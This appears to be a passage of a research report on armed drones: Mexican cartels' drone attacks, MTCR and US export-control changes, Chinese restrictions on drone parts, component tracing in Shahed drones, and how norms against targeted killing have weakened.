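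Much of the drones' effect comes from fear. David Mora of the International Crisis Group told CNN that in some areas of Mexico any buzzing sound puts people on edge. Cartels film their attacks and circulate the footage, which Haugstvedt considers almost as important as the explosives. This resembles the Russian campaign around Kherson, except that no cartel has a government that denies the attacks on its behalf.

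Police and soldiers became targets early. In April 2021 a drone strike wounded two police officers in Aguililla, Michoacán. In August 2024 the army admitted for the first time that drone bombs had killed some of its soldiers, but said it still encountered far more roadside bombs (ABC News, *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*). Ministry records for 2025 list 16 attacks on army personnel with drones and improvised explosives, seven of them in Michoacán (Particle.news, *Mexico Logs 16 Armed-Drone Strikes on Army Across Five States*).

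In October 2025 attackers used drones to fly explosives into the compound of the state prosecutor's office in Tijuana, on the border with California. KEDT's *Mexican drug cartels use of weaponized drones causing concern on the border* (2026) reports that three drones carried devices packed with nails and metal fragments and damaged vehicles. Brookings instead describes one shop-bought drone with a crude "potato bomb" and names CJNG as the attacker. Nobody died. A car bomb does far more damage. One with 200 kilograms of explosives went off outside a police station in Zacatecas state in August 2026, injuring 11 people and damaging more than 60 homes. But the drones in Tijuana flew over guards whom a driver would have had to get past.

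Price matters for this kind of attack because a pilot who can afford to lose the drone can crash it into the target. The basic models soldiers have seized cost about $700, according to Notes de Seguretat's *Narco-drones* (2025), while CJNG and other rich groups use large agricultural drones built for spraying crops. CJNG could have paid much more, so it probably cares less about the price than about being able to order drones online without attracting attention. Price is a bigger consideration for small gangs.

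### What came from Ukraine

Cartels had armed drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war may have improved how they use them but did not start the practice. *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025) dates the first ones to 2017, and the defence ministry's count of attacks rose from five to 107 in the year before the invasion.

Some evidence suggests that cartels sent people to Ukraine for drone training. In July 2025 Defense News reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating Latin Americans with alleged cartel ties who had joined Ukraine's International Legion, its force of foreign volunteers, to get FPV training. Mexico's National Intelligence Center had warned Ukraine about them. *The Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America* (Ziemer, 2025) cites a report that a joint Ukrainian-Mexican investigation uncovered several cases. Small Wars Journal's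 *Importing Warfare* (2026) gives the most detailed account, of a Mexican with the call sign "Aguila-7" and suspected ties to the Zetas cartel. He entered Ukraine in March 2024 on false Salvadoran papers and completed drone training in Lviv.

These reports may largely come from the same investigation, and they don't connect a returned volunteer to any particular attack in Mexico. The evidence about techniques is stronger. NCITE found that CJNG had adopted FPV drones that explode on contact and had experimented with fibre-optic control, in which the drone trails a thin cable back to the pilot so that jamming cannot cut the link. Fibre-optic drones became common in Ukraine only recently, so the idea very likely came from there. However, experts whom CNN consulted in September 2026 agreed that there were no reports of criminals in Latin America using kamikaze drones, which contradicts both NCITE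 and Brookings unless the experts meant only purpose-built military models.

A cartel can copy drone techniques from the war in Ukraine without sending anyone abroad, because both armies there publish so much footage. Mexico's defence secretary said in 2023 that cartels made their explosive devices using internet tutorials. Cartels have also hired former Colombian soldiers to improve how they attach explosives to drones, according to InSight Crime, a website that investigates organised crime.

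A few trained people could make a large difference. Ginn and Goodwin asked serving Ukrainian drone pilots what a criminal group would need, and concluded that human expertise mattered most, especially that of pilots, engineers and workshop staff. Precise attacks on individuals need skilled pilots and careful reconnaissance, which is one reason gangs still employ hitmen. Ginn and Goodwin expected criminals to use drones mainly for smuggling and surveillance unless they gained expertise from the war.

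### Laws, jammers and terrorist designations

A 2019 Mexican aviation standard requires owners to register their drones and forbids flying them with weapons or explosives on board. Violations are punishable by fines. In August 2023 President López Obrador proposed prison terms of up to 53 years for criminal drone use, and a reform the following year set terms of 15 to 40 years, according to Particle.news.

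Long prison sentences deter only people who expect to be caught, and by mid-2023 the army had seized 25 drones and federal prosecutors 17, while the ministry had counted 605 attacks. The authorities have since had more success against the supply of bombs. In one operation in Sinaloa state in April 2025, they seized 2,889 drone munitions. Controls on consumer drone sales would apply before cartels obtain the drones, but they would also affect farmers and photographers.

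The army admitted in 2024 that it lacked anti-drone equipment for its patrols. By September 2026 it had 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border, Defence Secretary Ricardo Trevilla told reporters. The government had sent 800 soldiers there with such equipment, according to *Before Tijuana, there was El Paso* (Corpi, 2026). Trevilla said the results were good, but the attacks have been concentrated in Michoacán and Guerrero, hundreds of kilometres to the south. They have spread towards the border in recent years, so the deployment serves some purpose, though it seems designed at least partly to satisfy Washington.

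Jamming also has limits. Ziemer, who works at the think tank CSIS, told Texas Public Radio that Mexico could hardly jam cartel drones without severely disrupting civilian life. Fibre-optic drones are immune to jamming. The United States has also had trouble defending against drones. In February 2026 its aviation regulator abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for several hours. The White House blamed cartel drones, but Ziemer said the trigger was allegedly a balloon from a children's party. Days later the US military used a laser to shoot down a US border agency drone.

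In 2025 the United States designated six Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organisations. Mexico has long resisted calling cartel violence terrorism, partly because it fears that the label would invite foreign intervention. The attack data show no clear effect of the designation. NCITE attributed 20 attacks to La Familia Michoacana in 2024 and two in 2025, but 15 of the 20 took place in a single 72-hour campaign in March 2024. Without that campaign the number fell from five to two, a change too small to be meaningful when so many attacks are unattributed.

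### Why cartels have not attacked inside the United States

As of September 2025, US agencies knew of no cartel drone attack on anyone inside the United States, according to *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by FTO-Designated Mexico-Based Cartels* (2025), an assessment by the US National Counterterrorism Center, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. A year later, the US military's border task force still attributed drone incursions to smuggling and surveillance, according to El Imparcial's *Ejército de Estados Unidos neutraliza más de 300 drones no autorizados* (2026).

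Lack of capability does not explain this. Several cartels regularly fly drugs as far as 30 miles into US airspace, and those drones could carry bombs instead. In early 2025 cartels were making hundreds of flights a day, mostly to watch border agents, so they also know where the agents are. They have munitions near the border too. In October 2025 Mexican authorities arrested a suspected Gulf Cartel member in Reynosa, just across the river from Texas, with 18 drones and 151 explosives for them (Counter-IED Report's *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*). American defences would stop some attacks, but they do not stop most flights.

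Cartels also have less reason to attack in Texas, where they have no villages to empty and no rival's territory to seize. That explains only part of the difference, because cartels bomb Mexican police and soldiers, who interfere with smuggling just as American border agents do.

The biggest difference is the response a cartel can expect. NCTC assesses that cartels typically avoid actions that would bring unwanted attention from US authorities or endanger their cross-border business. They may fear American military force or closer inspection of the lorries and cars that carry most of their drugs. No public evidence shows which, and NCTC inferred its assessment from the cartels' behaviour, not from what their leaders have said. Even so, fear of the response fits the facts much better than inability does.

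Cheaper drones hardly affect a cartel's decision about whether to attack Americans, because the main deterrent has always been US retaliation rather than the price of a drone. Anonymity could affect it more. If no one knows who carried out most drone attacks in Mexico, a cartel might hope to strike across the border without being blamed. That would be risky, since the US could punish several cartels at once.

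The cartels' restraint could also fail for reasons unrelated to drones. A threat deters people only if they expect to be left alone when they comply, and the terrorist designations and American strikes on alleged drug boats may persuade cartel leaders that they will be targeted either way. NCTC mentions an uncorroborated report that some leaders had already authorised drone attacks on American personnel at the border, and warns that a change in circumstances might make cartels more willing to use violence there.

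This limit is a result of deterrence rather than a norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Americans and cartels both expect it to hold, but nothing suggests that cartel leaders consider it wrong to kill a border agent. If they stopped fearing retaliation, the limit would probably disappear soon afterward. Still, it has lasted through more than five years of cheap armed drones, which counts against the idea that a cheap weapon will inevitably be used wherever somebody has a motive.

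Evidence that the norm protecting civilians has eroded in Mexico would have to come from the conduct of people who once accepted it, not from that of the cartels. For example, it would be evidence of erosion if Mexican soldiers began bombing villages from drones and their government defended this by pointing to the cartels.

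## Export controls on drones and their parts

Mexican cartels can order their drones online because almost no export rule covers small civilian drones. Governments wrote the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the main international agreement on drone exports, to stop the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Since 2020 the United States has applied that agreement less strictly to large drones. Over much the same period, China and Western governments have added controls on parts for small ones.

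### How a missile rule came to cover drones

In June 1983, a US Defense Department working group tried to define a nuclear-capable missile, according to an account reprinted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. It chose a range of 300 km based on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread.

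A missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km now falls into Category I. The members have agreed to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of such systems, whatever their intended use, with only rare exceptions. They ban outright only the export of factories that make them. Governments review exports of less sensitive items, in Category II, case by case. These include every other uncrewed aircraft with a range of at least 300 km, however little it can carry.

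Each government applies the rules itself, so the main safeguard against cheating is a promise that if one member refuses to sell an item, the others will refuse too.

A cruise missile is an uncrewed aircraft that flies one way with a warhead, so a limit based on payload and range also covers drones. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) explicitly lists target drones and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. Some experts also feared that buyers would convert drones into missiles, although RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down that risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Crewed aircraft are exempt, so the sale of a drone can face a presumption of refusal that doesn't apply to a faster fighter jet carrying several tonnes of bombs, even if the drone carries less.

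### Four drones under the MTCR

The outcome for each drone depends on how the annex defines range and payload. Range is the farthest the aircraft could fly one way, in still air and on a full tank, ignoring the limits of its radio link. Payload is everything on board that is not needed to keep the aircraft flying, including bombs, bomb racks and cameras.

| Drone | Range by the MTCR's definition | Payload | Treatment |
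|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Far above 300 km | About 1,700 kg | Category I, refusal presumed |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Far above 300 km | 150 kg | Category II, case-by-case review |
| Shahed-136 | Up to 2,000 km | 40–90 kg | Category II, case-by-case review |
| FPV drone | Around 10–30 km | A few kilograms | Not covered |

The TB2 is the least obvious case because its usual reach is only 150 km. That figure reflects the limits of its radio link, which don't count under the annex. The TB2 can stay up for 24 hours, so it needs to average only 12.5 km/h to cover 300 km. It passes the range threshold many times over, and stays out of Category I only because its payload, 150 kg by the manufacturer's figure, is far below 500 kg.

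*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) puts the Shahed in Category II because of its range. Governments are also supposed to consider whether a buyer could trade fuel for payload, but a Shahed weighs only about 200 kg, so no such trade could raise its payload to 500 kg.

An FPV drone's range is at most a tenth of the threshold. But a crop-spraying drone that can fly out of its operator's sight is in Category II if its tank holds more than 20 litres, whatever its range, presumably because it could spread chemical or biological agents. Some of the agricultural drones that CJNG uses may therefore be on the list, although the short-range drones used to chase cars in Kherson are not.

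The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar agreement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, has lower thresholds, but FPV drones mostly fall below those too. The corresponding US rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), covers civilian drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes, and an FPV drone's battery usually runs out sooner. Separate US arms export rules cover drones built as weapons, but most FPV drones begin as civilian parts that a workshop assembles in the country that will use them.

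The MTCR's membership limits its effect as much as its thresholds do. Iran and China are not members, though China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. A UN Security Council resolution restricted Iran's trade in items on the MTCR list until October 2023, but Iran sent Shahed drones to Russia in 2022 anyway. Russia is a member, but the MTCR covers only its members' exports, so it did not prohibit Russia from buying the drones.

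### How Washington loosened the rule

The United States began asking the other members in 2017 to relax the rule for some drones. In March 2018 it proposed moving a group of slower drones from Category I to Category II. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) describes two years of talks at five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings of the regime. Ford, then the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation, wrote that many members supported the idea. But any member can block a change, and Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" and hinted broadly at Russia.

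On 24 July 2020 the United States, acting alone, announced that it would treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. These included the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. Ford argued that this was consistent with the MTCR, because a presumption of denial that nobody could overcome would be a prohibition. That is a fair reading of the text, but other governments did not necessarily share it. Close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to make the change, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.

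The speed limit kept strict controls on cruise missiles and fast jet drones, which Ford considered more likely to deliver a nuclear weapon. It has become a poor guide to conventional threats. Russia builds thousands of propeller-driven Shaheds a month, and they fly at less than 200 km/h.

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added to it on 3 January 2025. Its memorandum, summarised by the White House (2025), allowed more case-by-case approvals for partners with strong export controls and covered some missiles and space rockets as well as drones. It kept the ban on exporting complete factories. CSIS thinks the memorandum went further than the 2020 change because it was not limited to drones, but doubts that officials have applied it meaningfully. The 2020 policy had also disappointed its supporters, because the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance,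 which added delays and conditions.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would no longer presume refusal of drone exports and would review them much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Stone and Catchpole reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the change cleared the way for the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. Dent and Rumley (2025) note in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* that even under the old policy, the United States had approved eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, for Qatar that March.

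The Commerce Department then relaxed its rules on civilian drones on 20 January 2026. Exporters no longer need a licence to send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. They can also send longer-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence, if the drones fall below the Category I threshold. Fenwick's *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones* (2026) lists Mexico among the countries covered by the change for shorter-range drones. This will do little to help the cartels because they can already buy similar drones from China.

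Under the four tests of norm erosion, this counts as a change of doctrine that the government defends openly. In 2020 Ford still accepted the presumption of refusal and argued about when a government could set it aside. By 2025 Washington had dropped the presumption for drones, while still calling the MTCR an important part of its security policy. CSIS goes further and argues that the United States should aim to spread its missiles and drones to chosen partners. Governments that adopted that view would be rejecting the norm itself.

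### Cheap supply, rival sellers or an outdated rule

The availability of cheap drones helps to explain the 2026 Commerce rule. The department gave it as a reason, arguing in the Federal Register that consumers could now buy drones with formerly military capabilities "at significantly reduced costs". If a buyer can easily get the same drone from China, refusing an American company a licence loses the company a sale and achieves little else. This rule fits the explanation better than the other loosenings do, but it is a very small change, which the department expected to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

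Cheap drones are a poor explanation for the changes to MTCR policy. The United States first proposed changes in 2017, years before anyone was building FPV drones by the million, and the Reaper has remained expensive.

Competition from other sellers explains those changes much better. In September 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the new policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). That fear had some basis, since Dent and Rumley list Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq as traditional US partners that bought Chinese drones, in some cases after repeated refusals from Washington. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball 2020) reports that American drone makers had also lobbied for years for looser rules.

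Turkey's success is weaker evidence for this explanation than China's. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, and the TB2 is in Category II, so the presumption of refusal would not have stopped an American company from exporting a similar drone. CSIS attributes Ukraine's use of TB2s rather than American drones in 2022 to MTCR restrictions. But the TB2 is also much cheaper than a Reaper, and Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that Washington had held back large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

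Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center predicted in 2020 that the new policy would not win markets that China and Israel already dominated, partly because buyers were turning to smaller drones that Category I did not cover. The Saudi request suggests that some demand for large drones remains. Even if Stohl was right, American officials could still have loosened the rule because they expected more sales.

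The rule was also outdated, as Ford and CSIS argue. Its drafters chose 500 kg because of what a crude nuclear warhead might weigh, but Reaper buyers want to carry cameras and Hellfire missiles. This mismatch made the change easy to defend, but it doesn't explain the timing so well, because it had existed since the Reaper entered service in 2007. The United States tolerated it for another decade, until other countries were selling armed drones to its partners.

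Price may still have played an indirect part, since some competing drones were cheaper than American ones. But the changes to the MTCR policy did not make FPV drones easier to obtain, because the regime had never covered them. The changes also had no effect on Iran's sales of Shaheds. If the looser policy leads to more attacks on civilians, the attackers will probably be governments with drones that cost millions of dollars.

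### China's controls on small drones

Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, estimates that China supplies about 80 percent of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts. Ukraine bought 60 percent of DJI's output of Mavic quadcopters in 2023, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. The Chinese government is therefore probably the only one that could make short-range drones scarce.

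China announced export restrictions in the summer of 2023, after Washington accused it of helping Russia's war effort. From 1 September, exporters needed permission to sell long-range civilian drones and others that a buyer might convert for military use. A year later, China restricted sales of flight controllers, motors, carbon frames, radio modules and navigation cameras to Russia and Ukraine.

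The next restrictions had more to do with China's disputes with the United States and Taiwan. In October 2024 Beijing sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that supplies Ukraine's army, after the company won a contract from Taiwan's government, according to RFE/RL. Skydio had spent years building a supply chain outside China but still depended on Chinese batteries. By December, Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers were limiting or stopping deliveries to American and European companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Chinese restrictions target drone supply chains, vital for Ukraine defense* (2024).

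In August 2026 China imposed strict case-by-case review on listed drone exports to the United States (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). Broader rules that took effect on 18 November require licences for certain drones, autopilots and engines, and for some drone-making technology (Xinhua, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*, 2026). China also eased exports of some products now common in civilian use (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026). The new controls cover parts that Russia uses in its Shahed-type drones, and Ukraine welcomed them, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). The November rules have been in force for less than three weeks, which is too short to judge their effect.

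China's export controls look more like a tool of foreign policy than a sign that it has accepted a restraint norm. China says the controls serve national security and nonproliferation. If they were meant to restrain the war in Ukraine, one would expect China to treat both armies alike, and the evidence suggests that it often has not. In May 2025 President Zelensky said that China was selling Mavics to Russia but not to Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine. Zelensky has an obvious interest in saying so, but Tollast also found that Russia was getting more and more parts for small drones while China tightened its controls on Ukraine.

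### Western chips in Shahed-type drones

Conflict Armament Research's investigators examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones that Ukraine recovered between 2022 and 2024, and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of these came from companies based outside Russia and Iran, in 13 countries. Across all the Iranian drones the investigators examined, 48 percent of components carried the marks of American-owned companies. Such a mark does not prove that the part came from the United States, because many chip companies design their products but have them made by factories in other countries. Some parts were also counterfeit.

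Hayes's report found no evidence that the manufacturers knew where their parts would end up. Most parts are ordinary electronics. US law classes many of them as low-technology consumer goods, which exporters can sell without a licence unless the buyer, destination or intended use is restricted. A company that sells voltage converters to a distributor rarely knows who the final customer is.

Diversion usually begins with distributors and other traders. Houthi and Shahed drones have both used the same model of Japanese-made component. Investigators traced some of these components to a batch that went to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with a Chinese electronics firm as the stated final customer. In 2019 parts from that batch turned up in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia, and in 2023 investigators found the same model in wreckage in Ukraine.

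Some evasion networks belong to governments. Sahara Thunder, a front company run by Iran's defence ministry, helped to finance the sale of thousands of Shaheds to Russia and to set up production at Yelabuga. According to leaked emails, Russia paid partly in gold through a company in the United Arab Emirates. Ships carrying drone parts across the Caspian Sea switched off their tracking equipment. But most of the middlemen investigators traced had no direct link to any government and were trying to make money.

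Sanctions have done more to reroute Russian firms' imports than to stop them. KB Navis, a Russian company that makes satellite-navigation units for missiles, bought equipment from a European subsidiary until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its purchases from a Chinese supplier then rose sharply. Another Russian firm, Morion, was still importing components after the United States and the European Union had both sanctioned it. Its goods passed through a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned but the European Union had not.

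Western governments have belatedly drawn up a common list of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, with 50 entries defined by the customs codes that importers and exporters already use. The list covers more than 90 percent of the components in the sampled drones and missiles, but it is only a warning to traders in countries that do not apply the sanctions.

### Limits set by manufacturers

Manufacturers can also restrict their own drones with geofencing, software that checks a drone's satellite position against a map and stops it from taking off or flying in forbidden areas, such as around an airport. DJI built geofencing into its drones for years, but in January 2025 it replaced most of its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

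Geofencing works best against careless owners. A determined owner can install modified software or block the drone's satellite signal, and someone who builds an FPV drone from parts can use free flight software that has no geofence. A manufacturer would also struggle to draw the boundary in a war zone. If DJI disabled its drones around Kherson, Ukrainian rescue workers looking for victims would lose the use of them along with the Russian pilots hunting civilians.

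A manufacturer can take the blunter step of refusing to sell. DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, yet Ukraine bought most of the company's Mavics the following year. Shops and volunteers in other countries could buy the drones legally and send them on.

Makers of electronic parts have even less control over who buys their products. In January 2025 investigators asked a European company about one of its signal relays, which they had found in a North Korean missile. The company explained that many civilian industries use the relay, several distributors sell it, and individual relays have no serial numbers. It also could not monitor resales, including those online. Serial numbers would help investigators trace parts after an attack, but would not stop traders from reselling them.

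### Leaky or useless

Export controls can be worth having even if some goods get past them, as long as they make weapons more expensive, delay them or reduce their number. People often call the controls useless because controlled goods still turn up in the wreckage, but such finds show only that the controls don't stop everything.

China's restrictions raised prices. Within weeks of the September 2023 rules, Russian sellers of farming, surveillance and industrial drones had run out of stock or doubled their prices, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Hit by China's Drone Export Curbs* (2023). Mezha's *Prices of Chinese drone components have doubled due to China's export controls* cites a June 2025 Financial Times report from a trade fair in Shenzhen that the price of parts had more than doubled for foreign customers. DroneXL (2025) reported that smaller suppliers in particular were struggling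 to get export licences. Both price reports rely on what traders said, and part of the 2025 increase may have come from the trade dispute between China and the United States.

Armies would keep using FPV drones even if the price doubled. Davis estimates that the price of one Javelin missile buys more than 130 of them. At twice the price, the same money would buy 65, and if one in ten hit, they would destroy six or seven targets. At ten times the price, it would buy 13, which would hit one or two targets, hardly better than the missile. Tollast found that some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. A complete Chinese embargo could therefore remove much of the drones' cost advantage, at least until other countries expanded production, but no export control so far has come close to doing that.

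The US Army's budget gives some idea of what drones cost without Chinese parts, because American law bars the military from using Chinese cameras, radios and flight controllers in them. For 2026 the army priced a set of six small drones, with a ground controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. Part of the difference from Ukraine's prices comes from smaller orders. An executive at an American drone company told Tollast that reaching a price of a few hundred dollars without Chinese parts would require far larger production runs.

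The number of drones has increased enormously despite the controls. Ukraine's annual output has grown several times over since 2024. Hayes cites an outside estimate that Russia built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024, or roughly 590 a month. By early 2026, Russia's reported monthly output was more than nine times as high. Production might have grown even faster without the controls, but nobody can measure that.

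Shortages have tended to be local and temporary. Ukrainian units ran short of Mavics in 2025, but DJI also stopped making the Mavic 3 series that spring, so Chinese policy may not have been the only cause. Tollast concluded that Chinese restrictions might not threaten Ukraine's mass use of drones in the near term, partly because Ukrainian workshops can redesign a drone around whatever parts they can get.

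The supply of parts for the Shahed shows little sign of long delays. A Shahed that Ukraine recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made in the second week of January. The part went from the factory to Iran, into a drone, and on to the battlefield in about three months.

Sanctions may have had more effect on Russian missiles. In a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29 percent of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those made in 2023. This is only one missile, but it suggests that Russia had to replace some of its foreign suppliers. Russia still built the missile, so the sanctions may have made production harder without stopping it.

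The best evidence for export controls comes from the MTCR's original work on missiles. Even CSIS, which wants to scrap the presumption of refusal for close allies, credits the regime with making missile programmes more expensive, slowing them and helping to end a few. It lists Iraq, South Africa and Brazil among the countries whose Scud-type programmes stalled or were reversed. The suppliers then were a few like-minded governments whose companies led the world in the technology. Neither condition holds for drone motors and voltage converters. Similarly, the embargo on the Houthis is more likely to stop missile parts than drone engines.

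Export controls on cheap drones have raised prices and caused some shortages, but drones and parts still get through, and no army or armed group is known to have given them up because of the controls.

### Strict controls or reform

People who favour strict controls worry most about precedent. Van Diepen, a former US nonproliferation official, argues in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that if the United States uses its "national discretion" to sell to its friends, it will find it harder to object when other governments use theirs to sell to America's adversaries. Van Diepen had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify one for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Seven years later the Biden memorandum extended the loosening to some missiles, although nothing shows that the drone exception caused this.

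Critics also object to the likely buyers. Kimball noted in 2020 that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two governments that stood to gain from the new policy, had carried out air strikes on civilian targets in Yemen. The United States would attach conditions to how a buyer may use the drones, which China might not do. But those conditions protect civilians only if the US government is willing to enforce them against a valuable customer.

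CSIS argues for reform on the grounds that American restraint in exports encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone and missile industries and opened the market to China, which sells drones without American limits on their use. The United States thus lost sales and influence without keeping drones from the buyers. Reformers also want allies to have enough conventional missiles and drones to deter Russia and China, partly so that countries such as Japan and South Korea do not seek nuclear weapons instead.

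The reformers have the better argument on large drones when the buyer already has another supplier, as Saudi Arabia does. Van Diepen's warning applies more strongly to factories, because a customer with a factory can replace the drones it uses and perhaps sell others. Iran's help with the plant at Yelabuga did far more to spread the Shahed than any single shipment could have. The MTCR's absolute ban would not have covered that plant even if Iran had been a member, because it applies only to factories for Category I systems. CSIS wants the United States to relax even that ban for its closest allies.

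Reformers disagree about what should replace the old rule. The Mitchell Institute (2021), a US air power think tank, wanted Congress to define drones as aircraft, which would have removed American drone exports from the MTCR. CSIS would judge sales by the buyer rather than by the drone's range and payload. It would approve sales to close allies by default and strictly control sales to rivals. Dent and Rumley also support the looser policy, but want Washington to set clear limits on who can buy which drones and to monitor what happens to them after the sale.

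None of these proposals would do much about cheap drones, because the MTCR never covered the smallest ones and the main suppliers of the rest are Iran and Russia. Hayes's more relevant proposal is for governments to pay closer attention to who ends up using the goods and to hold distributors responsible for checking their customers, rather than adding ever more goods to control lists. Investigators who traced hundreds of supply chains repeatedly found the same few large distributors. Supervising them is much easier than controlling every voltage converter, although the traders would probably look for new suppliers, some of them in countries that do not enforce the rules.

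## Was price the cause? Comparisons with other weapons

The United States dropped its presumption against exporting Reaper drones while each one still cost well over $10 million, so a government can give up a restraint on a weapon that is still expensive. The histories of assassination, aerial bombing, poison gas and landmines also fit poorly with the idea that low prices are the main reason restraints fail. If that idea were right, armies would have kept to their limits on expensive weapons and abandoned their limits on cheap ones.

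### Targeted killing with expensive drones

A targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in the attacker's custody. In 1976, after a Senate committee uncovered CIA plots against foreign leaders, President Ford issued an executive order banning assassination, and every president since has reaffirmed the ban, according to the legal website Lawfare. When the CIA began killing suspected al-Qaeda members with Predators in the early 2000s, hardly any other state could have done the same.

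*Not completely the new normal* (Jose, 2017) follows the argument over this practice between the US government and Human Rights Watch. At first the government denied the killings, refused to discuss them, or let other governments take responsibility. Under pressure to explain itself, it eventually argued that it was at war with al-Qaeda and that targeted strikes killed fewer bystanders than other uses of force. American officials did not dispute the rules on distinction and proportionality, but they applied them far from any recognised battlefield. Human Rights Watch answered that treating the whole world as a battleground undermined the protections of international law.

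Jose places the turning point in May 2011, when American commandos flew by helicopter to Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan and shot him. Many who had condemned targeted killings celebrated or kept quiet, and Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, said that justice had been done. The killing that, on Jose's account, did most to make the practice acceptable did not involve an armed drone, and people accepted it because of who bin Laden was.

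Human Rights Watch then stopped trying to block a norm that permitted such killings and sought to narrow it instead. It wanted the CIA excluded, and it objected to strikes on unidentified men based only on militant-like behavior. Its case was strengthened in December 2013, when a drone strike on a wedding procession in Yemen may have killed up to 12 civilians. The Obama administration published civilian casualty totals in 2016 and ordered future governments to do so every year. Jose counts this as a partial success, but President Trump revoked the reporting requirement in 2019.

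The rule on when a state may strike first was loosening too. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, which traditionally meant one that left no time for deliberation. Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence*, found that the Obama administration worked systematically to redefine imminence so that it could cover terrorists who give no visible warning. They also concluded that several of the eight other countries they examined, including China, India and the United Kingdom, had largely followed the American model. The American effort was under way by 2011, years before Islamic State began arming quadcopters. Some of the permissiveness that people now blame on cheap drones may therefore have begun when drones were still expensive.

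Other governments did not tolerate every kind of target, though. In *Membership has its Privileges*, Keating (2022) notes that most states barely criticised the American strikes, which led some scholars to fear that assassination would become an ordinary tool of foreign policy as drones spread. But Keating found that the killings had stayed limited to violent groups outside the society of states, and compared membership of that society to a firewall. Dozens of governments had armed drones by then, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain why they spared one another's officials. The American drone strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in January 2020 is the main difficulty for this view.

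The firewall has looked much weaker since 28 February 2026, when Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on the first day of the war with Iran. Duroy and Trenta argued in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead* that states had gradually normalised assassination since the early 2000s, to the point of killing a sitting head of state without any legal justification. An article in Just Security, a US law forum, argued that American acceptance of the killing had ended what remained of Ford's ban. *Killing Khamenei* (2026), a reply in Verfassungsblog, raised the same concern about precedent but disputed that Khamenei died outside an armed conflict. This matters because an army may lawfully kill enemy commanders in wartime, but killing a foreign leader in peacetime is assassination by any definition.

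The law is disputed, but the norm against assassination has weakened considerably over the past 25 years, mostly because of killings by commandos, Reaper drones and one of the world's best-equipped air forces.

### Strikes on alleged drug boats

Since September 2025 the United States has been blowing up boats it accuses of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By the start of December 2026, the strikes had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported that a strike on 30 November killed six people.

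American crews used to stop such boats, seize the cargo and arrest the people on board. After the first strike, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said openly that US forces had destroyed the boat on the president's orders instead of intercepting it, and would do so again. President Trump posted a video of the attack. The administration calls the crews narco-terrorists and claims the authority to kill them, but has not published evidence of who they were. Human rights groups and some legal experts call the killings illegal, and Colombia's government has accused the US government of murder.

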